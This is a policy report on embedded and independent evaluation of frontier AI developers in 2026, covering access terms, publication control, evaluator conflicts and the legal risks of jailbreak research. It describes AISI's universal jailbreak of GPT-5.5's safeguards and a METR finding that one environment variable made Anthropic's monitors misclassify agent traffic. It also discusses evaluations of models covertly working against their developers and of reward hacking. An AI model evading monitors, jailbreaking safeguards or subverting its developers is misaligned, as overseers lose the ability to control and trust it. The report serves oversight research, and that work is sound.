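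Even a strong team with early access may not get to test the product that customers will use, as happened to AISI, the UK government's institute, with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to Transformer, AISI rated GPT-5.5 the world's most capable model on individual hacking tasks. The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI still planned to release it to the public, relying on safeguards to refuse dangerous requests from people the company hadn't vetted. AISI found a universal jailbreak for those safeguards after six hours of expert work.

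OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own testing with outside red teamers had confirmed that the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking. But AISI couldn't test that configuration properly, so its last clear result was that it had beaten the safeguards.

GPT-5.5 may still have been safe to release, since the fix may have worked and OpenAI also monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts. But blocking jailbreaks that people have already found is much easier than withstanding another six hours of attack by the team that found one so quickly. OpenAI could have tested the fix by holding the release until AISI had tried again to break the model's safeguards. AISI could not require this, and Transformer points out that companies are not obliged to act on what such testers tell them.

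### The September 2026 pledges

Embedded evaluators are supposed to see much more than pre-release testers do, because they work in the developer's offices and use its systems. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the first such assessment took place in March 2026, when one METR researcher spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring. Among other flaws, METR found that changing one environment variable, a setting that programs read as they run, made Anthropic's system misclassify an AI agent's traffic, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR thought this flaw would be very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

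The second assessment was METR and Redwood Research's six-day investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Although the investigators were embedded, they couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responded on September 12 by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access". Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but committed to very little.

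The White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits signatories to less than Amodei and Altman promised. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could arguably keep that pledge by hiring a firm to test its models through an API. The difference became important in November, when OpenAI presented its first embedded assessments as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's promise and took the omission as a sign that the company was backing away from it.

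Anthropic was first, announcing a partnership on September 18 with Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, will red-team models, assess their alignment and test safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. On October 15, Anthropic said it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

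EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that a six-person METR team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. The team has nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

Google and Meta had taken part in METR's Frontier Risk Report earlier in the year, but METR's evaluators weren't working inside either company.

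### OpenAI's four pilots

On September 22, ten days after Altman's promise, OpenAI published its priorities for outside assessors. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) explains that OpenAI wanted them to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is adequately managing an activity's risks. They would check whether the evidence held up, whether staff had followed the stated conditions, and whether training rewarded deception. OpenAI expected several assessors to divide the work by expertise, which already sounded more like a set of specialist contracts than like hiring a few extra employees.

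OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organizations: Apollo Research and METR, which had both taken part in earlier evaluations; Transluce, a nonprofit that studies model behavior; and Goodfire, an interpretability company. The table compares their pilots with METR's work at Anthropic.

| Team | People and time | Main question | Models and records | Contact with staff | Who pays |
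|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October; end date unclear | How risky are Anthropic's models, and how good are its safety practices? | Internal tools and systems, much as Anthropic's risk team has | Direct contact, under Anthropic's general definition of embedding | Anthropic supplies equipment and offices; payment unclear |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Could models covertly work against OpenAI, and would it notice? | As announced: selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, intervention and monitoring records | Pre-approved staff; others only after involving OpenAI | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power; payment unclear |
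| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | What do a model's internals reveal about problems in training? | Model internals | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings | Unclear |
| METR at OpenAI | Unclear | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and what did its tests miss? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Unclear | Unclear |
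| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; team size unclear | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw reasoning; selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | No interviews in the published terms | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing power, devices and workspace |

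These pilots are far larger than the earlier ones. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will put in about 100 person-weeks, compared with the three person-weeks METR spent at Anthropic in March. Transluce will have less working time than its six weeks suggest, because they include the end-of-year holidays.

The four organizations also have different roles. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as an independent check the way it might count METR's assessment.

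METR has the most freedom. Within the run that OpenAI selected, it can set its own priorities and adjust its searches and experiments as it learns. It has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again.

### What "employee-like access" would include

Altman's phrase is vague because employees of an AI company don't all have the same access. Charnock and colleagues sensibly suggest giving evaluators the same access as staff who do similar risk assessments or as senior alignment researchers. Evaluators should also get anything else they ask for unless the company gives them a specific reason for refusing. In practice, this means letting evaluators see code, checkpoints, and internal messages, talk freely with staff, and choose which questions to investigate.

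OpenAI comes closest to offering code and checkpoints, listing both among the resources assessors may receive, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo was supposed to get selected checkpoints, and METR can sample them from one run. The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* include many transcripts from earlier training runs but don't mention code or checkpoints.

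Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four teams can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. This makes it considerably harder to study how the company handles risk. Staff messages would be the obvious place to find out, for instance, why OpenAI let its evaluation continue after the alert that preceded the Hugging Face attack.

Contact with staff is restricted too. Von Arx said that only two of the four teams seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches them and isn't on the approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. These arrangements help an evaluator who wants to interview a particular engineer, but do little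 for an engineer who has noticed something worrying and doesn't want her managers to know she is talking about it.

METR can choose its own questions within a run it didn't select. Transluce can ask for more access as it goes, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will at least report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can judge how much the limits mattered.

None of OpenAI's pilots therefore provides employee-like access, and Transluce says so about its own pilot. METR's arrangement at Anthropic probably comes much closer, since Anthropic's risk team is a good standard of comparison. But the arrangement is only a few weeks old, and most of what outsiders know about its terms comes from Anthropic. METR's reports will show whether its staff could pursue a question without restriction.

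Three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired later said they feared it was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" and said OpenAI now wanted to drop it quietly. Korbak has an obvious grievance, but he also knows better than most people what such investigators need.

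Mowshowitz is more generous. He thinks OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners for valuable investigations, and that people should welcome this while saying clearly that it falls short of what Altman promised. His view seems about right. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the first pilot with a broader one in early 2027, but they haven't finalized the details.

### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI

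Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disputing the pilot's scope. In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Chen was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision during their talks.

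The two statements may be less contradictory than they sound. Chen's word "initial" suggests that OpenAI meant to start small and perhaps add more later, while Meinke described the full scope as OpenAI now interpreted it. Only the correspondence between them could show who is right about the scope.

If Meinke's description is accurate, the access is narrower than what OpenAI announced. For the first stage alone, OpenAI promised access to selected models and checkpoints, along with monitoring systems and the behavior they had flagged. Such access also couldn't support the conclusions Apollo was supposed to reach. One of the four claims concerns what models did during internal use, which nobody can check by looking at part of one model's training. Apollo might still find out whether that part of the training rewarded subversion, which would be worth knowing but would help check only part of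 one claim.

Nightingale similarly concluded in a memo that the access was insufficient to assess the claims and was less than OpenAI had announced. The memo isn't a completely independent opinion, since Nightingale's founder had already criticized the program in November.

Apollo had accepted the pilot knowing it wasn't ideal. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) notes that Apollo had earlier said the terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. *Apollo Research's Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published in September, had also warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

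Apollo Research did secure the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public, which it regards as essential. If the talks fail, it can report publicly that it couldn't answer most of its questions. That would make it hard for OpenAI to claim that the pilot had found its models safe, but readers still wouldn't know whether the models are subverting their developers.

### Objections to relying on permission

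The most basic weakness of access by permission, as the Apollo dispute illustrates, is that the company can narrow or withdraw it. Transluce can take complaints to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives, and then to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, though it may well side with Transluce. Evaluators also have a reason to complain gently, because they need the company's agreement for the next assessment.

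The companies also tend to give permission to organizations they already know. METR is now working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo had tested models from both before its pilot. Someone like Ines has no realistic way to get access, however good her question is. The companies have good reasons for this preference, since few organizations can do the work, and Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. But if the same few groups assess every company, they may miss the same things at each one. Charnock and colleagues add that, until the field grows, embedded work may draw evaluators away from pre-release testing and research.

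The third objection is that the company influences what outsiders ask. OpenAI picked the training run for METR and the subject for its economics grants. A company can benefit from this even if it picks hard and important questions, as OpenAI arguably did with Apollo's, because the public still learns nothing about the problems it leaves out.

Companies answer that outsiders working in their offices are a security risk, since they may overhear secrets unrelated to the assessment. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that on-site work can be safer than remote testing, which often means sending access credentials over the internet. A company can log what evaluators do and require a waiting period before they join a competitor. Certain senior bank examiners in the US, for example, have to wait a year before they can accept paid work from a bank they supervised. With strict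 enough rules, an evaluator could be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be able to leave for a rival immediately. Security is therefore a good reason to vet evaluators and restrict what they take home, but a weaker reason to stop them from reading messages that hundreds of employees can read.

Hosting an embedded team also takes staff time, but much of the work resembles onboarding any new employee, and going without a team can be expensive. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". An embedded team that prevented one such incident would probably save the company many times what it cost, though nobody can promise that it would prevent one.

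OpenAI and Anthropic both point out that embedded evaluation has no settled standards. That is a fair reason to begin with pilots, but it doesn't explain everything, since OpenAI already knew that its own employees use Slack. Draft standards also exist. Transluce will use one, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, to describe its working conditions, which should make its pilot easier to compare with others.

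A company that volunteers for evaluation takes legal and reputational risks that rivals avoid by refusing all evaluators. Evaluators may find something embarrassing, and a court could order them to hand over their records, as a US court did with a consultant's report on a data breach at Capital One. Charnock and colleagues worry that these risks could discourage the most cooperative developers or lead them to offer shallower access. This problem is hard to fix with better contracts because it exists because taking part is optional. The law requires banks and nuclear plants, by contrast, to let inspectors in.

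## Control over publication and the independence of evaluators

Evaluators who work with a company's permission often need its agreement to publish what they find. Companies have good reason to require this, because someone who has seen internal documents could reveal trade secrets or describe a security hole before it is fixed. But a company can also use this right to avoid embarrassment, and readers usually can't tell why something was left out.

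### Six degrees of control

A contract can give the company any of these powers, listed roughly by how much they could keep from the public:

1. *Notice*: the company reads the text before publication and can respond, but can't change it.
2. *Delay*: the evaluators wait while the company fixes what they found.
3. *Redaction*: the company can remove secrets from the text.
4. *A ban on unreleased models*: the evaluators can't publish results about models the public can't use, even if the results contain no trade secrets.
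5. *Approval*: the evaluators can publish only a text the company has accepted, so it can object to their conclusions as well as their facts.
6. *Veto*: the company can stop publication for any reason.

A delay can do more harm than a redaction if the company releases a dangerous model in the meantime. An unlimited right of approval lets the company block publication by never approving. Evaluators' independence therefore depends heavily on whether the contract sets deadlines, restricts the grounds for objecting, and lets evaluators tell readers about any delay, redaction, or refusal.

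### What evaluators have agreed to

| Agreement | Company's power | What readers learned or will learn |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, November 2025 | Written approval of any publication; results from unreleased models are confidential | The contract's terms are confidential too, though OpenAI published these excerpts |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Approval by OpenAI's legal and communications staff | METR described the approval right |
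| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary | METR described this and signed off on the final text |
| METR at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redaction of any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Advance copy, redaction requests, no results on internal-only models | Whether these limits meaningfully affected the conclusions |

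Under the terms OpenAI published in 2025, a tester could need the company's permission to publish, and also to tell readers that this permission was required. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several testers published their work.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". An informal understanding probably works well for routine findings, but it's least reliable when a finding is bad enough that the company wants to enforce the contract.

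METR's November agreement with Anthropic was better for readers. Anthropic said it made extensive redactions to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR says the table and other notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but have to trust METR about what the redacted evidence showed.

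Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with external safety experts, wrote its September 2026 principles for outside assessors, which are less restrictive than the company's 2025 contract terms. Constantin reports that the principles would give companies time to fix problems before findings are published and let them request redactions. A request is weaker than a right to redact, but what happens if an assessor refuses depends on the contract. Under the principles, assessors should also be able to "reach their own conclusions" about OpenAI's safeguards.

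Transluce has editorial control over its report, but its agreement goes beyond redaction and bars it from publishing results on internal-only models. The public could therefore miss some of the most important findings, since an internal-only model was behind the Hugging Face attack. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report, so at least people with some authority over the company will see it.

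Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work may not be enough when it wants to use employees' informal statements, because OpenAI has a process for confirming them. Asking a company to attest that a statement is accurate can catch honest mistakes, such as an engineer misremembering how a monitor works. But if evaluators can't use a statement until the company attests to it, the company can keep out an employee's criticism by declining to attest to it, without redacting anything. Evaluators could avoid this by publishing the statement along with the company's denial or refusal to confirm it.

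### Payment, conflicts of interest and future access

An evaluator can have complete freedom to publish and still not be independent, because it may depend on the company's money, have staff with personal ties to the company, or fear losing future access. Working without payment doesn't guarantee control over publication either. METR (2026) took no payment for its work on Claude Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic could edit the summary.

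They also need different remedies. For payment, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter says evaluators shouldn't accept any reward that depends on their findings or have other significant business with the company. But an evaluator on a fixed fee may still want the next contract, so the letter also asks for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, which would make them less dependent on the companies they assess.

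Personal conflicts of interest are easier to handle, because an organization can usually assign someone else. Apollo Research says it excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company.

An evaluator's dependence on future access is the hardest kind to remove. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) recommends written, multi-year access terms that cover duration and renewal, and asks whether evaluators can publish, replicate and continue their work. Under such terms, an evaluator could publish an alarming finding in March without losing her chance to test the next model in June, though she might still worry about renewal.

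Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing on access rights before a review begins, so that the company can't easily restrict access after evaluators discover something worrying. They also warn against giving a company too much control over evaluators' notes and records.

### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) credits it to Conrad Stosz, Karson Elmgren and colleagues, and dates the first version to 2025. Some of the people who wrote the standard now work at Transluce, METR and SecureBio, so evaluators helped write the rules that apply to them. The standard comes with a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results.

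The most detailed criticism so far is by Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, who argues that the clauses on control and conflicts of interest have large gaps:

| Clause | What it asks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, control | That the company under evaluation had no organizational or financial control over the evaluator | Control by one of that company's competitors |
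| 2.4, conflicts of interest | That the evaluator clearly disclosed relevant potential conflicts | Ties through siblings, friends or colleagues, and donors' stakes in AI companies |
| 2.4(3), ownership | Disclosure of equity stakes, including a competitor's stake in the evaluator | The clause requires disclosure but doesn't forbid the stake |
| 2.4(5), employment | Whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor | Recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers |

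One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, but METR could correctly answer "No" to the checklist's employment question because the evaluator didn't work at Anthropic yet. Scientific journals' disclosure rules often cover a longer period. *PNAS*, for example, counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

Goodfire's work at OpenAI illustrates the problem of evaluators with ties to a competitor of the company they assess. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still owns a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but clause 2.2 would not prevent Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. For comparison, two American heart associations let guideline panelists with ties to a competing product join the discussion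 but not vote on the affected recommendations.

He concludes that AEF-1 makes evaluators look independent when the industry has captured them. That seems too harsh, because the general wording of clause 2.4 arguably covers a pending job offer, and his source for the METR example is METR's own disclosures. But the clause leaves evaluators to decide which of their own conflicts are relevant, and people are bad at this. Specific questions about the past four years, job discussions and close relatives would fix much of the problem with little effort, though evaluators would still want to be invited back.

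### How much a favorable report should reassure readers

Control over publication affects what readers can conclude from a favorable evaluation. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of having a serious flaw, and that evaluators find the flaw 80% of the time when it exists and never report one that doesn't.

Out of 1,000 such models, 200 have the flaw. The evaluators find it in 160 of them and miss it in 40. The other 800 models are sound, so 840 get a favorable report:

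P(flaw | favorable report) = 40 / (40 + 800) ≈ 4.8%

The report has reduced the probability of a flaw from 20% to about 5%. Now suppose that companies get evaluators to soften half of the 160 unfavorable reports until they read as favorable. Another 80 flawed models then appear to have passed:

P(flaw | favorable report) = (40 + 80) / (40 + 80 + 800) ≈ 13.0%

A reader who doesn't know about the softening will think the model is nearly three times safer than it is. If companies softened every unfavorable report, all 1,000 models would seem to pass and the probability would return to 20%, the same as without any testing.

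Disclosing redactions helps readers judge which favorable reports to trust. Suppose the softening happens through redactions, and evaluators add a note whenever a redaction affected their conclusions. All 80 softened reports then carry a note. Companies also have real secrets to redact, so suppose one in ten of the other 840 favorable reports carries a note too. That adds four reports on flawed models and 80 on sound ones.

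- With a note, the probability of a flaw is 84 / 164, or about 51%.
- Without a note, it is 36 / 756, or about 4.8%.

If evaluators add a note to any report that has been redacted, readers can trust an unmarked report as much as before and be very suspicious of a marked one. This works only if evaluators are allowed to add the note and do so honestly. It doesn't help when evaluators soften their wording because they hope to be invited back, since there is then no redaction to disclose.

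If companies vetoed half of the unfavorable reports instead of softening them, the published favorable reports would be as reliable as before, but the public would hear nothing about 80 flawed models. Readers could become suspicious about a missing report only if they knew the evaluation had taken place, which is a good reason to announce evaluations in advance, as Transluce and OpenAI did.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

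Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 1, Sinkewicz (2026) reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who were accused of sharing confidential company information. The article cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that they had allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety organization.

OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of its "clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called the violations a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It didn't say publicly what each researcher had done.

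The researchers dispute this, and their accounts differ. Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI reasoning monitorable, and the researchers' joint letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, 2026) adds that OpenAI told Balesni it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which was available to her because of an IT error, and had reported it within minutes.

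Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. Korbak may have had a duty to talk to METR and still told it something he shouldn't have. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, even to an evaluator who has promised confidentiality. But OpenAI left its other employees to guess what they could share, and employees who have to guess will probably say less. The three researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

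If employees' silence lowered the evaluators' chance of finding the flaw in the earlier example from 80% to 60%, the evaluators would miss 80 flawed models instead of 40. The probability of a flaw after a favorable report would then be 80 / 880, or about 9%, even if the company never changed the report's text.

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks for candid one-on-one conversations with staff, but its clause on retaliation protects only the evaluators. Companies could extend that protection to staff by stating in writing what employees may tell an evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who follows those rules in good faith. Employees would also need a way to contact evaluators without going through their managers. OpenAI could still dismiss someone for leaking a trade secret, but an engineer in Korbak's position would know beforehand which conversations could get him fired.

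## Legal risks for independent AI researchers

A researcher without an agreement doesn't need a company's approval to publish, but she has no contract that permits her tests. If Ines, the linguist, jailbreaks a chatbot in Zulu from an ordinary account, she could in theory face anti-hacking charges, a suit for breaking the terms of service, a copyright claim or a privacy complaint. No AI company is known to have sued anyone over good-faith safety testing, and no prosecutor is known to have charged anyone for it, but companies have closed researchers' accounts. Most of the relevant court cases concern social networks, job sites and a police database, so nobody can be sure how a judge would treat a jailbreak.

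### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a US law from 1986, is mainly a criminal statute, but it also lets victims sue. Its broadest provision applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or "exceeds authorized access", and obtains information. This provision covers almost any computer connected to the internet. A private plaintiff usually must also prove losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Other provisions cover damaging a computer, for instance by overloading it.

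Courts have long disagreed about whether breaking a website's rules makes access unauthorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police officer had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he hadn't violated the act, because people exceed authorized access only when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, and not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. But in a footnote, the Court left open whether a contract, and not just a technical barrier, can put something off limits.

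A rule against jailbreaking seems to limit the purposes for which someone may use a model, so under *Van Buren*, breaking it probably doesn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A company would have a stronger argument for a violation if a researcher extracted something it had hidden, such as the raw chain of thought.

*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) involved research closer to what AI researchers do. Academics wanted to create fake profiles on hiring sites to test them for discrimination, and they asked a federal court in Washington to rule that prosecuting them would violate the First Amendment. The judge found that breaking a site's terms of service wasn't a crime under the CFAA, and dismissed the case because the academics therefore didn't need protection from prosecution. The ruling is encouraging, but a district court's decision doesn't bind other courts.

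In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, a data company kept copying public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. The federal appeals court for California and other western states concluded in 2022 that the CFAA probably doesn't cover pages that anyone can see without logging in. The ruling is of limited help to AI researchers, who usually need an account. The same court had ruled in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) that a company violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook, where a login was required, after Facebook had explicitly revoked its permission. A researcher who returns to a service after a ban may therefore face more legal risk than she did when she broke the rule that led to it.

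### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. Under the definition Longpre and colleagues quote, researchers must act solely to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability", try to avoid harming anyone, and use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety. The department also said it wouldn't treat breaking a public website's terms of service as exceeding authorized access.

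Someone who discovers that a chatbot leaks other users' files easily fits the definition, but someone who finds that it gives worse medical advice in Zulu may not, because bias and inaccuracy aren't obviously security flaws.

The Justice Department's charging policy for the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) only guides how federal prosecutors use their discretion. The CFAA also lets people and companies sue, and the department can't waive their right to do so. State prosecutors can bring charges under their own computer crime laws, and a future attorney general could withdraw the policy.

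### Breach of the terms of service

Clicking "I agree" usually forms a contract. To win a suit for breach, a company generally has to show that a contract existed, that it kept its side, that the user broke theirs, and that it suffered damage as a result. If someone jailbreaks a chatbot whose terms forbid it, the company can probably show all of these except damage.

hiQ's case shows that contract law can matter more than anti-hacking law. Seven months after hiQ's success in the appeals court, a lower court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. In December 2022, hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and agreed to stop scraping and delete the data.

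*X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* shows how hard it can be to prove damage. The center, which later posed as teenagers on ChatGPT, had published reports about hate speech on X. X sued in 2023, seeking millions of dollars for lost advertising. It claimed that the center had scraped posts in breach of X's terms and had used another organization's login to a data service. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, and X appealed. The judge reasoned that advertisers had left because of what the reports said, not because of how the center got its data, so X couldn't recover those losses for breach of contract. The CFAA claim failed because X hadn't shown the kind of technological harm that the act covers.

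By the same reasoning, an AI company would struggle to recover damages from a researcher for the bad publicity that followed her findings, but it can close her account without proving any harm.

### The 2024 copyright ruling on AI research

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act, added in 1998, prohibits circumventing technology that controls access to a copyrighted work. A plaintiff must show that the technology requires something like a password or decryption in normal use, and that the defendant bypassed or disabled it without the copyright owner's authority. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office.

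In the round that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics wanted it to cover "trustworthiness" research more broadly, including research on discrimination, sexual imagery and other harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote in support of such research, and NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, backed an exemption. An app developers' association, representatives of entertainment companies, and the organizations behind DVD and Blu-ray copy protection opposed the request. They argued that it was too broad and premature, and that the real obstacle was AI companies' terms of service.

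The Copyright Office agreed with them about the obstacle. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) calls the research valuable and probably noninfringing, but recommends refusing the exemption because section 1201 isn't what prevents it. Companies control their own services and could still ban researchers if the exemption existed. The office also went through the usual techniques and found that they probably aren't circumvention:

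- *New accounts.* A researcher who logs in with valid credentials hasn't bypassed the login system, even if the company banned her earlier. Most district courts that have considered similar conduct agree. Hacking the login system would be different.
- *Rate limits.* These make users slow down but don't require a password or anything similar. A program that waits longer after each error message is complying with the limit, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to write one.
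- *Jailbreak prompts.* The system processes them like any other prompt. A nearly infinite variety of prompts already gets through the filters, so the filters don't control access in the sense the law requires.
- *Fine-tuning.* Safety training is unlikely to count as an effective access control, since customers can undo it by accident.

NTIA and the Copyright Office disagreed about one kind of jailbreak, tricking a model into revealing its system prompt (the company's standing instructions to it). NTIA thought this would be circumvention, but the Copyright Office considered that unlikely.

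Supporters of the exemption said fear of section 1201 was discouraging research, but according to the U.S. Copyright Office, they gave no specific example of a project abandoned because of it. The office also worried that an unnecessary exemption could backfire by implying that research outside its terms was illegal.

The researchers lost the petition but got much of the legal reassurance they wanted. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomes the reasoning but stresses that it isn't an exemption. Breaking encryption for AI research that has nothing to do with security probably remains illegal, for example. A judge would probably take the office's interpretation seriously but wouldn't have to follow it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) pointed out before the decision that even a full exemption would leave researchers exposed to the CFAA.

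In the next round of exemption requests, now under way, supporters of new exemptions have until December 7, 2026, to submit evidence and opponents have until February 22, 2027, with replies due a month later, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030. The office has grouped the requests into ten classes. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) names several, including captioning, video games and smart TVs, but none about AI research. It also reports that the office intends to renew the existing exemption for security research. In 2024, the office declined to interpret that exemption as covering AI trustworthiness research, and noted that it applies only to devices the researcher lawfully acquired or has the owner's permission to test.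 Ines meets neither condition when she tests a chatbot on the company's servers.

### Privacy law

Privacy law matters mainly when a researcher obtains information about real people. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British equivalent, anyone who stores or analyzes personal data for research needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest, and has to protect the data. These duties apply even when the data is public. For example, the researchers who got ChatGPT to output people's contact details in 2023 would have had to consider these rules if European law had applied to their work.

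In Britain, it is a crime to knowingly or recklessly obtain personal data without the consent of the organization that controls it, although people who can show that they acted in the public interest have a defense. The US has no general federal privacy law of this kind, but the Stored Communications Act prohibits intentionally accessing a communications service without authorization and obtaining stored messages.

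### The UK Computer Misuse Act and reforms abroad

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to use a computer with the intent to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized, even if no damage results. A more serious offense covers unauthorized acts that intentionally or recklessly impair a computer. The act has no general exception for research. Computer Weekly reports that many British security professionals think the act could make criminals of them, because they sometimes need to access a computer without explicit permission.

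On December 3, 2025, the UK security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a legal defense for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they follow certain safeguards (Computing, *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act*, 2025). By May 2026, the government planned to include the reform in a National Security Bill, but Jen Ellis, a cyber policy adviser to the government, told The Record that the proposal was "much narrower" than the safe harbor researchers had hoped for. A defense that covers only vulnerabilities might also exclude most research on bias or harmful advice.

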